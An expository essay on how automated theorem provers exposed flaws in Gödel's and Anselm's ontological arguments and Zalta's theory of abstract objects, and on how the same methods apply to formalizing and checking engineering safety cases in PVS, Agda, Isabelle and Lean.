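The contradiction comes sooner in KB or S5, because v can access the world where the reasoning began. Steps 4 and 5 show that it follows even in K, which assumes nothing about accessibility, provided that the premises are true at every world. Benzmüller and Scott confirm this, and Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, add that the derivation works with or without the Barcan formulas. So choosing a weaker modal logic or a different kind of quantifier does not make the 1970 text consistent.

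The derivation doesn't use A4 or the definition of a Godlike being, and it needs only half of A1, the claim that a property and its negation are never both positive. Anderson's weakening of A1 keeps that half, so that change alone would not have removed the contradiction. Scott's extra clause removes it because, under it, a property that nothing has can't be an essence of anything.

### From LEO-II's output to a readable proof

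Automated provers usually choose what to substitute for a variable by matching formulas against each other. But Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta report that LEO-II guessed blindly when it substituted "being different from oneself" for a variable that ranges over properties. A person would more naturally test Gödel's definition of essence on properties that things actually have, where it has no obvious problem.

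LEO-II's proof was hard to follow because it used the translated premises, in which every □ had become a quantifier over worlds. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo describe understanding and verifying it as time-consuming. They reconstructed it in Isabelle and improved the notation so that it hides the translation and looks like ordinary modal logic. The reconstruction depends on stating step 1 above as a separate lemma, which they call the empty essence lemma. Given that lemma, the rest of the proof takes a few lines.

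The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory GoedelVariantHOML1* contains a recent version that anyone can run. It follows the order of Gödel's manuscript, in which A2 comes last. Isabelle first accepts proofs of T2 and of the step from the possible to the necessary existence of a Godlike being. After adding A2, the file calls Nitpick, which finds no model. The file then proves the empty essence lemma and derives "False" in six steps. A1 and A2 imply that the impossible property is not positive, but together with A5 and the lemma they also imply that it is positive.

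### Was the omission a slip?

One reply is that Gödel just forgot a clause and that his idea is unharmed. In a discussion on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2022, *Odifreddi*) called the fault a "minor, fixable bug" and said that people had known about it and its fix before LEO-II found it. Benzmüller (2022) answered that, as far as he knew, nobody had reported the inconsistency earlier. Chow agreed that this discovery was new, and explained that he had meant only that people already knew the argument needed repair as literally stated.

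In his introduction to the 1970 text in Gödel's *Collected Works*, the philosopher Robert Adams had observed that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of any object, and that undesirable conclusions follow, but he did not call the premises inconsistent. Scott had added the missing clause because it seemed natural. He told Kanckos and Lethen that he did not know at the time that consistency depended on it (*The Development of Gödel's Ontological Proof*, 2019).

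Gödel's papers support the view that he omitted the clause by mistake. Kanckos and Lethen describe an undated set of notes in which his definition of essence includes it. But they think the 1970 text can still count as his final version, since he had said he was satisfied with the proof. Benzmüller and Scott leave open whether he meant to omit the clause. A mistake seems the most likely explanation, because Gödel can hardly have wanted contradictory premises and the clause fits the ordinary meaning of "essence". Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026), in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, hold that Scott's changes leave the essential content and structure of the argument intact.

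It would be misleading to conclude that the discovery was unimportant.

The error also concealed a gap in the argument. While the premises were contradictory, a prover could derive any step from them, including the claim that a Godlike being is possible. After Benzmüller and Scott restored the clause, the provers could no longer prove that claim. The proof succeeded again only after Benzmüller and Scott formalized Gödel's footnote about conjunctions of any number of positive properties.

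Benzmüller and Scott also removed the contradiction another way, by keeping the definition of essence and changing what "necessarily implies" means, so that an impossible property no longer implies everything. But before they added the footnote's principle, Nitpick found a model of the new premises that contains no Godlike being and in which the impossible property is positive. Anyone who repairs an inconsistent argument has to choose what it should have meant, then check the repaired argument from the beginning.

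### A paradox in the theory of abstract objects

A fault in Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects was harder to explain as a careless mistake. The theory is meant to account for things such as numbers, possible worlds and fictional characters, and it distinguishes two ways an object can be related to a property. Pinkerton, a real detective, *exemplifies* being a detective, meaning he has the property in the ordinary sense. Sherlock Holmes only *encodes* it, meaning the stories attribute it to him. Under a central axiom, for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties meeting that condition.

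Without restrictions, this leads to a paradox that Romane Clark described in 1978 and George Boolos later reconstructed independently. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let a be an abstract object that encodes only K. If a exemplifies K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify. That property can only be K, so a does not exemplify K. But if a does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify, so it exemplifies K.

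Zalta blocked the paradox with a rule that no formula about encoding may be used to define a property. The rule did not cover formulas inside a definite description, a phrase of the form "the thing that …". Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017), in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*, show how K gets back in:

```
K,  not allowed:  [λx ∃F(xF ∧ ¬Fx)]
K′, allowed:      [λx G ιy(y = x ∧ ∃F(xF ∧ ¬Fx))]
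```

Here `λx` means "being an x such that", `xF` means "x encodes F", `Fx` means "x exemplifies F", and `ιy` means "the y such that". G is any property that everything has. If x encodes a property that it does not exemplify, the description picks out x, which has G, so x has K′. Otherwise the description picks out nothing, and x does not have K′. K′ applies to exactly the same objects as K, so the paradox returns.

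Daniel Kirchner, then a master's student at Freie Universität Berlin, came across the problem while mechanizing the theory in Isabelle. He wanted every permitted term to obey the basic rule that an object has the property of being such that φ exactly when φ is true of it. He and his colleagues could not derive the rule for terms like K′, and they used Isabelle to show that it can fail in the models underlying the mechanization. They then assumed the rule for such terms and derived a contradiction.

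Kirchner had built a layer on top of the translation, and proofs in that layer can use only the axioms and rules of Zalta's theory. The researchers reproduced the contradiction there, so it could not be a by-product of the translation into higher-order logic.

The repaired theory still allows terms such as K but no longer assumes that every such term stands for a property. Zalta already used a free logic, in which a term may refer to nothing, for descriptions like "the largest number", and he and his colleagues extended it to terms for properties. The reasoning about a now shows only that K does not stand for a property. They report that they made this revision without losing any important theorems.

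### Why a successful proof is not enough

Gödel's 1970 premises contradict each other, so Isabelle accepts both a proof that a Godlike being necessarily exists and a proof that none does. Premises that imply both C and not-C also imply any statement D, because "C or D" follows from C, and D then follows from "C or D" and not-C. An audit that stopped once Isabelle had accepted the proof of existence would have passed the argument.

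A contradiction in the premises may not show up in the proof that auditors read. Gödel's steps are individually reasonable. They refer to the property of being different from oneself, which Gödel counts as not positive, but none of them treats it as an essence, which the contradiction requires. A contradiction among premises that a proof does not use is harmless to that proof, so listing the premises used reduces what auditors have to check. Such a list would not have shown that the contradiction was harmless to Gödel's argument, which uses A1, A2 and A5, the axioms that produce it.

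A safety case could go wrong in much the same way. Suppose its authors define a safeguard as covering a type of attack if it blocked every recorded attempt of that type. They also state that every covered type has at least one recorded attempt, and that one type has never been recorded. Because there are no recorded attempts of that type that the safeguard failed to block, it covers the type by definition, and the premises contradict each other. As with Gödel's definition, the fault lies in a case that the authors probably did not have in mind. Adding a clause to the definition that requires at least one recorded attempt removes the contradiction.

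### Exhibiting a model, and its limits

The standard way to rule out a contradiction is to exhibit a model, a situation in which all the premises are true, as Nitpick did for Scott's version. But some consistent premises have no finite model. For example, only infinite collections satisfy the premises that every number has a successor, that different numbers have different successors, and that zero is not a successor. A search through finite models will never succeed for such premises, so someone has to construct a model by hand inside a stronger theory. *Computer-Verified Foundations of Metaphysics* (Kirchner, 2024) describes such a construction for the revised theory of abstract objects. The construction guarantees that the theory is consistent if higher-order logic is.

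That condition can't be removed entirely. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof wouldn't be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, as the blog post *what if peano is inconsistent* (2011) points out. Kirchner expects that higher-order logic may be too weak to supply a model for a more general version of Zalta's theory that also includes abstract relations, and the problem was still unsolved in 2024. Safety cases should rarely have this problem, since they mostly concern limited numbers of systems, tests and safeguards.

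Finding a model shows only that the premises could be true together. The model may look nothing like the situation they were meant to describe, as with the model in which the impossible property is positive. Benzmüller and Scott noticed this because they had Nitpick report whether that property was positive in each model. Reviewers of a safety case can do something similar by adding facts that any realistic model should include, such as that the developer has deployed at least one system and that someone has tried to attack it. If the model finder finds a model without these facts but not with them, the premises may be consistent only in a world where nothing has happened yet.

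## Hidden, redundant and question-begging premises

A consistent list of premises can still mislead readers about what an argument rests on. The proof may not need one of the premises, it may use an assumption that the list omits, or one premise may amount to the conclusion. Researchers ran into all of these problems when they encoded the oldest ontological argument, from Anselm of Canterbury's eleventh-century *Proslogion*, in theorem provers. Anselm argued that we can conceive of a being than which nothing greater is conceivable, and that if it did not exist in reality, we could conceive of something greater, namely a being just like it that does exist.

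### From three premises to one

Edward Zalta, the author of the theory of abstract objects, worked on the argument with Paul Oppenheimer, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines. In 1991, Oppenheimer and Zalta, in *On the Logic of the Ontological Argument*, reconstructed it without modal logic, because they thought that none of its steps depends on a claim about possibility. Call a being unsurpassable if it is conceivable and nothing conceivable is greater. With C for "conceivable", G(y,x) for "y is greater than x" and E for "exists in reality", the reconstruction is:

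```
U(x)           :=  C(x) ∧ ¬∃y(G(y,x) ∧ C(y))      x is unsurpassable
g              :=  ιx U(x)                        God is the unsurpassable being

Premise 1:         ∃x U(x)
Premise 2:         ¬E(g) → ∃y(G(y,g) ∧ C(y))
Connectedness:     ∀x∀y(G(x,y) ∨ G(y,x) ∨ x = y)

Conclusion:        E(g)
```

Here `∃x` means only "there is an x among the things we can talk about", whether or not x exists in reality. There is an unsurpassable being by Premise 1, and only one by connectedness, since one of any two would be greater than the other. So "the unsurpassable being" refers to something, and nothing conceivable is greater than it. If it did not exist in reality, something would be greater than it by Premise 2, which is a contradiction.

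Twenty years later, Oppenheimer and Zalta gave the argument to Prover9, an automated prover for first-order logic. Their input had ten statements, including definitions and logical principles about descriptions. Vestrucci (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and in God's Existence*, reports that the proof used only five of them, and that Premise 1 and connectedness were not among the five. The output led to the one-premise argument that they published in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011):

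1. Suppose that g does not exist in reality.
2. By Premise 2, something conceivable is greater than g.
3. Nothing can be greater than g unless "g" refers to something. So there is exactly one unsurpassable being, and g is that being.
4. Nothing conceivable is greater than g, which contradicts step 2.

Step 3 replaces Premise 1 and connectedness. It relies on Zalta's free logic, in which a simple statement is false if one of its terms refers to nothing. In this logic, the second half of Premise 2 can be true only if there is a unique unsurpassable being, even though the premise is worded as a cautious conditional.

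### The critics and the correction

The philosopher Paweł Garbacz objected in 2012 that the remaining premise begs the question. If God exists in reality, the "if" part of Premise 2 is false, so the premise is trivially true. Premise 2 also implies that God exists in reality, so the two claims are equivalent, and an atheist has no reason to accept the premise. Oppenheimer and Zalta had already conceded part of this in 2011, when, according to Vestrucci, they wrote that the simplified argument fails to demonstrate God's existence to the extent that Premise 2 lacks independent support.

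Garbacz also found faults in the Prover9 input. Prover9 has no notation for descriptions, so Oppenheimer and Zalta paraphrased them. Kirchner and colleagues describe such workarounds as a general drawback of first-order provers. In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), Oppenheimer and Zalta acknowledge that their paraphrase was unfaithful. They had introduced the name "g" with an axiom stating that g is the unsurpassable being, and Prover9 assumes that every name refers to something. The "definition" of God therefore already included what Premise 1 and connectedness were supposed to establish. With a better paraphrase, Prover9 needs all three premises. Oppenheimer and Zalta still regard the one-premise argument as valid, though it is not the proof that Prover9 found.

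The better paraphrase also weakens Premise 2, which becomes trivially true if there is no unsurpassable being. Oppenheimer and Zalta (2022), in *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II*, defend a refined version of the argument against its critics. In Vestrucci's account, the new premise applies to every x: if x is unsurpassable and does not exist in reality, then something conceivable is greater than x. This premise does not imply the conclusion on its own, which answers the charge that a single premise does. But the suspicion behind the charge remains, because nothing conceivable is, by definition, greater than an unsurpassable being, so the new premise is equivalent to "every unsurpassable being exists in reality". Someone who grants that an unsurpassable being exists in the understanding but doubts that it is real will reject this premise.

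### What a list of used premises shows

In *Anselm's God in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), the philosopher Ben Blumson repeated the exercise in Isabelle, a proof assistant that can express descriptions. Isabelle assumes that every term refers to something, so Blumson added a "null individual" for empty descriptions to refer to. He labeled some predicates "atomic" and stipulated that none of them is true of the null individual.

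At first the one-premise argument failed, and Nitpick found a countermodel. In any such countermodel, "g" refers to the null individual and something nevertheless counts as greater than it. Blumson excluded this by adding the premise that "greater than" is atomic, and Isabelle then accepted the argument. He ended up with two proofs of the same conclusion:

| Assumption | Original proof | Shorter proof |
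|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | used | not used |
| Premise 2 | used | used |
| Connectedness | used | not used |
| Identity is atomic | used | used |
| "Greater than" is atomic | not used | used |
| No atomic predicate is true of the null individual | not used | used |

Neither list contains the other, so there is no single answer to which premises the conclusion depends on. The shorter proof has fewer premises about God and greatness and, as Blumson notes, more controversial premises about logic. A proof that leaves out a premise shows that the conclusion follows from the others. But a premise that appears in a proof may still be dispensable. Showing that the argument needs it requires deleting it and finding a countermodel.

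The lists can also clear up old disputes. Blumson found that no version of the ontological argument needs the assumption that "exists in reality" is atomic. A reader of Kant would have expected that assumption to be the weak point, because Kant objected that existence is not a predicate.

He also examined a defense of Premise 2 by the philosopher Ted Parent, which derives it from further premises. One of them is that "exists in the understanding" is atomic. But people understand the phrase "the largest positive integer", so the largest positive integer arguably exists in the understanding. If that predicate is atomic, then such a number exists. Parent himself considers the premise questionable for this reason.

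### Rushby's tests for begging the question

John Rushby, who has also written on machine-checked safety cases, turned the charge against Premise 2 into tests that a proof assistant can help to apply. Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, takes a suspect premise Q, the other premises P and the conclusion C, and distinguishes three ways in which Q can beg the question:

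- Strictly: given P, Q is equivalent to C.
- Weakly: Q becomes equivalent to C once P includes a mild further assumption.
- Indirectly: after routine steps have used up P, Q supplies exactly what the proof still needs.

He applied the tests in PVS to several versions of Anselm's argument. Their variables range over beings "in the understanding", and God is a being than which none is greater. With R for "exists in reality", two of the suspect premises are:

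```
Greater1:  ∀x(¬R(x) → ∃y y > x)
Greater2:  ∀x∀y(R(x) ∧ ¬R(y) → x > y)
```

Greater1 fails the strict test in Oppenheimer and Zalta's setting. Suppose God is real and x is not. Then x is not God, so by connectedness one of the two is greater. Nothing is greater than God, so God is greater than x. The conclusion therefore implies Greater1, and PVS confirmed the derivation.

The logicians Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter read Anselm's phrase as "something than which there is no greater" rather than "that than which there is no greater". Their version therefore does not require uniqueness or connectedness, and Greater1 passes the strict test. If there are two beings, only one of them real, and neither is greater than the other, the conclusion is true but Greater1 is false. But the two become equivalent again if we assume that a being than which none is greater must also be greater than everything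 else. Rushby considers that assumption mild, so Greater1 begs the question weakly.

Eder and Ramharter preferred Greater2, together with the premise that something exists in reality. Rushby could not show that Greater2 begs the question under either of the first two tests. While building the proof in PVS, however, he noticed that it closely matched what the proof needed. After some routine steps, there was a real being a and an unreal being b than which none is greater, and proving "a > b" would complete the contradiction. Replacing a and b with variables gives Greater2 exactly. To Rushby, such a premise looks reverse-engineered, though he doesn't doubt that Eder and Ramharter proposed it sincerely.

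Rushby also objects that Greater1 can be rewritten as "whatever is not real is not God", and that PVS can then complete the proof even when he tells it to ignore the definition of God. The rewritten argument would work equally well for a perfect island, which was the monk Gaunilo's parody of Anselm. Rushby concludes that the original wording is empty too. That seems too quick, because a definition can be the reason for believing a premise even if the proof never uses it, and Rushby concedes in a later addendum that Anselm's wording does suggest a reason. In *Mechanized Analysis of Anselm's Modal Ontological Argument*, Rushby (2022) reaches a similar verdict on Anselm's other argument, from the next chapter of the *Proslogion*. He finds the published formalizations essentially alike and the argument trivial once the modal axioms are in place.

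### Trying the tests on simpler arguments

Suppose an engineer reasons as follows:

1. Either the pump or the valve failed.
2. The valve did not fail.
3. Therefore, the pump failed.

Given line 2, line 1 is equivalent to the conclusion, so line 1 begs the question in the strict sense. Rushby accepts this result for every argument of the form "p or q; not q; therefore p". He reasons that once we accept "not q", we cannot believe "p or q" without believing p.

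Yet the argument may be informative. A pressure reading might support line 1 and a valve inspection might support line 2, and neither requires anyone to know beforehand that the pump failed. Rushby adopts an informal account from the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which a premise begs the question if the arguer's belief in it depends on a reason to believe the conclusion. Equivalence is at most a sign of such dependence. A proof assistant receives the formulas without the reasons for believing them, so it can't distinguish the engineer's argument from a circular one.

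In the review argument from the beginning, the premise "every system that passed the review is safe" passes the strict test, because the safety of system A implies nothing about other systems. The narrower premise "if system A passed the review, it is safe" fails the strict test, because it is equivalent to the conclusion once we know that A passed. The general premise still fails the indirect test. After using "A passed", the proof needs "A is safe", and replacing A with a variable yields the general premise. Bridge premises in safety cases will often fail this test, because their purpose is to close the gap between evidence and claim. A failed test gives a reviewer reason to ask what supports the premise.

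Rushby shows that a strict enough test for question-begging could reject every premise of every valid argument. If P and Q together imply C, then Q by itself implies "if P, then C", and a test that rejected every premise implying such a conditional would reject both P and Q. The weak test has the same problem if nothing limits the further assumption, since adding "if C, then Q" always makes Q equivalent to C. Rushby therefore requires the assumption to be plausible and innocuous. He also suggests rejecting only premises that yield the conditional by simple rearrangement and by unfolding definitions, though Greater2 is a borderline case even under this restriction.

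Some results of Rushby's tests are plainly false alarms. In Eder and Ramharter's version of Anselm's argument, the first premise is that some being is God. The conclusion, that a real being is God, implies this premise, so the premise strictly begs the question. Rushby exempts it because the argument needs it to get started. Oppenheimer and Zalta object that begging the question is a fault of arguments, not of premises. Rushby replies that critics have always traced the fault to particular premises, but he accepts that his tests don't discriminate finely enough.

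### Lowe's argument and computational hermeneutics

Anselm's formalizers mostly argued about premises that were already on the page. The modern argument of the philosopher E. J. Lowe raises the problem of premises that are missing. In outline, it runs:

1. Some necessary abstract beings exist (numbers, for instance).
2. All abstract beings are dependent.
3. Every dependent being depends for its existence on an independent being.
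4. No contingent being can explain the existence of a necessary being.
5. Therefore, a necessary concrete being exists.

Lowe defines God as a necessary concrete being and adds several premises about explanation. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalized his argument in Isabelle. Silvestre and Béziau (2018), in *Formal Approaches to the Ontological Argument*, describe Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's method. The two provisionally decided which sentences to treat as true and which should follow from which, chose a logic, and then adjusted the formalization step by step, with automatic feedback on each change. This produced a series of versions, each meant to improve on the one before.

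Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call this computational hermeneutics, after the theory of interpretation. An interpreter understands a sentence through its words, but learns what the words mean from the inferences the author draws with them. Validity is therefore evidence about meaning, and a formalization that makes a competent author's argument invalid may be wrong. The method can require several hundred tests of a single argument, which is practical only because provers and model finders are fast. In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also select among the valid formalizations, keeping those that still support or attack the other arguments in the debate as the author intended.

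One premise they added, which is not in the outline above, is that whatever is abstract is necessarily abstract. Without it, the number seven could be abstract in our world and concrete in another, which Lowe can hardly have intended.

An added premise can also make others redundant. Suppose that a being which depends on another cannot exist without it, and that every being is either abstract or concrete. Take a necessary abstract being. By lines 2 and 3, it depends on an independent being, which must be concrete because all abstract beings are dependent. The abstract being exists in every possible world, so the concrete one does too. This proves the conclusion without line 4 or any other premise about explanation.

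The exact wording of the addition matters. If dependence were defined as "x cannot exist without y", everything would depend on itself, so nothing would be independent and lines 1 to 3 would contradict each other.

In this cycle, the software only finds proofs and countermodels and lists the premises that a proof used. Many premises, including the conclusion itself, would exclude the situation a countermodel describes, and the countermodel doesn't determine which one to add. People have to recognize that a concrete number seven is absurd, propose a premise that rules it out, and judge whether that premise is plausible.

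Fuenmayor and Benzmüller follow a principle of charity, which tells interpreters to look for plausible unstated premises that make the argument valid. Any argument can be made valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion", so they also look for consistency, simplicity and freedom from circularity. Because they kept revising until the argument was valid, the validity of the final version is no evidence that the original text was complete.

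### Whose premise is it?

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they asked themselves how far they had departed from the author, and whether an added premise fitted what the author had said elsewhere. Philosophers have proposed more general criteria for judging formalizations. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also take from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap a useful distinction between meaning postulates, which fix how an author uses words, and factual claims. An author who uses a word in a certain way is already committed to the corresponding postulate, but a new factual claim belongs to the formalizer until the author accepts it.

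The distinction is not always sharp. "No mammals live in water" is a factual error if whales count as mammals, but someone could define "mammal" to exclude them. Connectedness is similar. Oppenheimer and Zalta need it because they read Anselm as speaking of *the* unsurpassable being, while Eder and Ramharter read him as speaking of *an* unsurpassable being and do without it. Blumson points out that connectedness rules out ties, although two people might well be equally great. It is a substantial claim about greatness, and whether Anselm is committed to it depends on how one translates a Latin phrase.

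Unlike Anselm, the people who wrote a safety case can usually tell us which reading they meant, so a reviewer who finds a countermodel can ask them whether they accept the premise that would exclude it. If they reject that premise, their argument still has a gap, even though the reviewer's repaired version is valid.

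## Writing a safety case as axioms and rules

In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) worked out how to turn a safety case into input for a proof assistant. He used a short argument from C. Michael Holloway, a safety researcher at NASA. It concludes that a control system is acceptably safe because its developers dealt with every hazard they identified and built the software to suitable integrity levels. An integrity level is a grade of rigor in software development, and more dangerous functions require a higher one. Rushby thought safety cases suited automation because their arguments are long but contain few difficult steps.

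### The example in PVS

The example centers on one rule. If the safety claim is appropriate for the system and its context, and the system handles every hazard, then the system is safe:

```
appropriate(claim, system, context)
  ∧ ∀h ∈ allhazards(claim, system, context): handles(system, h)
  → safe(claim, system, context)
```

The predicates `appropriate`, `handles` and `safe` are uninterpreted, as is the function `allhazards`, which stands for some set of hazards without specifying its members. Handling a hazard means eliminating or mitigating it.

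The rule is stricter than Holloway's sentence, which covers only the hazards that the developers identified. A team that never looked for hazards would satisfy the sentence even if its system were dangerous. To apply the rule, the safety case needs an additional premise that the developers identified every hazard.

That premise depends on human judgment, which Rushby brings into the logic through a predicate called `good_doc`. It means that a document is adequate for its purpose:

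```
good_doc(approp_claim_doc)  →  appropriate(claim, system, context)
good_doc(hazard_doc)        →  allhazards(claim, system, context) = {H1, H2, H3}
```

`hazard_doc` stands for the hazard analysis report. If the report is adequate, H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards. PVS can't use this list until a reviewer reads and accepts the report and adds `good_doc(hazard_doc)` as an axiom. The deduction is then trivial, as Rushby concedes, but the file records what supports each claim and that somebody approved the document. Separate versions of `good_doc` can distinguish the developers' approval from the reviewers'.

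Holloway's example rates hazard H2 as potentially catastrophic and allows such hazards a probability of at most one in a million per year. The developers can't eliminate H2, so they have to show that they mitigate it. They use fault tree analysis, which works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. With `fta` for the probability that this analysis yields and `sil` for the required integrity level, the axioms are:

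```
mitigate(s, h)  ↔  fta(s, h) ≤ max_prob(severity(h))
                   ∧ integrity(s, h) ≥ sil(severity(h))
mitigate(s, h)  →  handles(s, h)

max_prob(catastrophic) = 1/1,000,000
sil(catastrophic) = 5

good_doc(hazard_doc)        →  severity(H2) = catastrophic
good_doc(H2_fta_doc)        →  fta(system, H2) ≤ 1/1,000,000
good_doc(H2_integrity_doc)  →  integrity(system, H2) = 5
```

Once reviewers have approved the three documents, the proof is short:

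1. H2 is catastrophic, so its probability may be at most one in a million, and the software needs integrity level 5.
2. According to the fault tree analysis, the probability is at most one in a million.
3. The software has integrity level 5.
4. The system therefore mitigates H2, and so handles it.

If the analysis had supported only a limit of two in a million, PVS could not have completed the proof.

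The axioms state the limit as a number without "per year". If the analysts had calculated a probability per hour, PVS would accept the same proof, even for a system that runs continuously and has an almost 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The rule also treats each hazard separately. A system with a thousand catastrophic hazards, each just within its limit, would count as safe even though the risks could add up to one in a thousand per year. Adding units and a limit on the total risk would fix both problems, but a person would have to notice them first.

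Rushby also gave PVS a fuller version, in which formal verification eliminates H1 and fault tree analysis covers H3 as well as H2. At the end, PVS reports which axioms the proof used. They include the top-level rule, the rules for eliminating and mitigating hazards, and the probabilities and integrity levels attached to each level of severity. PVS also lists the `good_doc` axioms, which cover:

- the choice of safety claim
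- the identification of the hazards and their severity
- the elimination of H1
- the probabilities of H2 and H3
- the integrity level of the related software

Whoever certifies the system can work through this list, because the conclusion depends on people having judged each of these items correctly.

### Why hazard identification stays uninterpreted

Rushby could have defined the set of hazards instead of leaving `allhazards` open. A predicate `ishazard` would then pick out the real hazards from all the potential ones:

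allhazards(claim, system, context) = {h | ishazard(h, claim, system, context)}

Rushby considers the two versions almost logically equivalent, but he objects to the definition because it implies that an objective set of potential hazards exists and that analysts only have to sort through it. In practice they use checklists and structured discussions to think of things that could go wrong, and they may miss some. The uninterpreted function leaves this work to human judgment, which the hazard report has to explain and justify.

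PVS therefore can't discover a missing hazard. Using `ishazard` wouldn't change this, because the proof would still need the premise that there are no hazards other than H1, H2 and H3, and that premise would have to be supported by the same report. Leaving the function open loses no real check, and it doesn't give readers the impression that a machine has gone through every possible hazard.

### Checks on the document and checks on the inference

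Researchers have since built several tools for assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security. Some tools check only the form of the document, such as whether every claim a step cites exists. Others check whether the sub-claims imply the claim above them.

Makoto Takeyama and Yoshiki Kinoshita write assurance cases as programs in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. In Agda, a proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is a program of that type. The type checker, which looks for mismatched types as in other languages, therefore also checks the argument. The top of Rushby's example could look like this:

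```
data Hazard : Set where
  H1 H2 H3 : Hazard

postulate
  Appropriate Safe : Set
  Handled  : Hazard → Set
  rule     : Appropriate → (∀ h → Handled h) → Safe
  claimDoc : Appropriate
  doc1     : Handled H1
  doc2     : Handled H2
  doc3     : Handled H3

handled : ∀ h → Handled h
handled H1 = doc1
handled H2 = doc2
handled H3 = doc3

systemSafe : Safe
systemSafe = rule claimDoc handled
```

The `postulate` block contains the uninterpreted terms and the premises. The function `handled` must return a proof for every hazard, so Agda rejects the program if an author adds H4 to the list without adding a proof for it. But the program's opening lines also rule out any other hazards, and no document supports this. Rushby's version at least ties the list to a report that somebody has to approve. Takeyama and Kinoshita divide an assurance case into a theory, which contains the vocabulary and basic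 assumptions, and a proof within that theory. Agda checks the proof, but reviewers have to judge the theory.

Isabelle/SACM checks much less of the argument, although it runs inside a proof assistant. SACM, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, is a standard format for assurance cases. In *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) keep the argument outside Isabelle's logic so that a case can combine formal statements with prose. The writer of a case declares claims with one command and links them with another. In *Isabelle/SACM*, Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) list only checks of form. Isabelle confirms that each item a command refers to exists and has the right type, and that the entry obeys the rules of the standard. A writer could link the claim "the door is green" to "the door is secure", and Isabelle would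 accept the link as long as both claims exist.

Nemouchi and colleagues tested the tool on Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure area. One security requirement is that the door may unlock for an ordinary user only if the user's token (an access card) carries a valid authorization certificate, or if the token is otherwise valid and the user's fingerprint matches. They modeled the system as a state machine and proved two theorems in Isabelle. The first is that no operation violates certain conditions. For example, the system must find an authorization certificate or a matching fingerprint before it waits to admit a user. The second is that, if these conditions hold, the latch goes from locked to unlocked only if the user has the required credentials.

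In the assurance case, this result supports the sub-claim that the model meets the formal requirement. The case also needs the sub-claims that the model represents the real system and that the formal requirement matches the written one. Both remain in prose, and the second takes some interpretation. The written requirement is that the system be in possession of a token when the latch unlocks. But in the model, the door unlocks only after the user has removed the token, so the system relies on what it read from the last token presented. This is a sensible reading of "possession", but Isabelle doesn't check it.

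Researchers at the University of Toronto use Lean to check the inference. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024), in *PLACIDUS*, define assurance cases as a type of object about which Lean can prove theorems. A goal stands for a proposition, and a strategy divides a goal g into sub-goals g₁ to gₙ. A case is deductive if every strategy in it satisfies

(g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₙ) → g.

Proving this separately for each strategy would take a lot of work, so the researchers prove reusable templates. One template divides a goal of the form "every x in S has property P" into goals about subsets X₁ to Xₙ. It is valid if the subsets together cover S, because every x in S then belongs to at least one of them. Once Lean has checked this proof, engineers who use the template only have to show that their subsets cover S.

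Murphy and colleagues applied the method to a family of 36 possible infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. They wanted to show that after an alarm goes off, a pump gives no dose until the alarm is deactivated. A search of their pump model returned all the alarm states, and the template created a goal for each, labeled with the optional features a pump needs for the goal to apply. One case could therefore cover all 36 pumps. The goals are guaranteed to cover every alarm state in the model because the model contains a definite list of them, which `allhazards` lacks. Separate evidence is needed to show that the model matches a real pump. The researchers designed this partial case themselves as a demonstration, and their diagram tool was not yet connected to Lean.

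These systems react differently to the same fault:

| Fault | PVS or Agda | Isabelle/SACM | Lean templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step cites a claim that does not exist | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| A sub-claim that the rule requires is missing | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| The rule itself is wrong | Accepted if it is an axiom | Accepted | Rejected |
| A model does not match the real system | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

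Lean can reject a wrong rule only if the terms in it have definitions. The template about subsets follows from logic and set theory alone, but Rushby's top-level rule doesn't, because nothing in the logic connects handling hazards with being safe. A developer could define "safe" as "handles every hazard", which would make the rule trivial to prove. Reviewers would then have to decide whether the definition is acceptable, which is much the same question as whether the axiom is true.

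### Defeaters and new information

Safety cases often have to change when engineers discover a problem. Suppose reviewers have approved a hazard report, which implies that there are only three hazards, and somebody then finds a fourth, H4. PVS, Lean and Isabelle/HOL use logics in which a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. If an engineer adds the premise that H4 is a hazard but leaves the approval in place, the premises contradict each other, and PVS could then prove anything, including that the system is safe. To avoid this, the engineer has to withdraw the approval too.

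Assurance 2.0, a method that Rushby developed with the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield, makes the search for such problems part of the case. Authors record doubts as defeaters and investigate them. The steps between claims should be deductive, while people judge how strongly the evidence supports the lowest-level claims. The aim is an indefeasible case, one whose authors are confident that no new information would change the decision.

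In 2024 Anitha Murugesan and colleagues, including Bloomfield and Rushby, automated part of this analysis with s(CASP), a logic programming system. They applied it to an assurance case for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones. In s(CASP), a rule can hold by default and have exceptions, so a defeater can act as an exception to the rule that supports a claim. For hazard H2, the idea would look like this:

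```
handles(h2)  :-  fta_ok(h2), integrity_ok(h2), not defeated(h2).
defeated(h2) :-  doubt(h2), not answered(h2).
```

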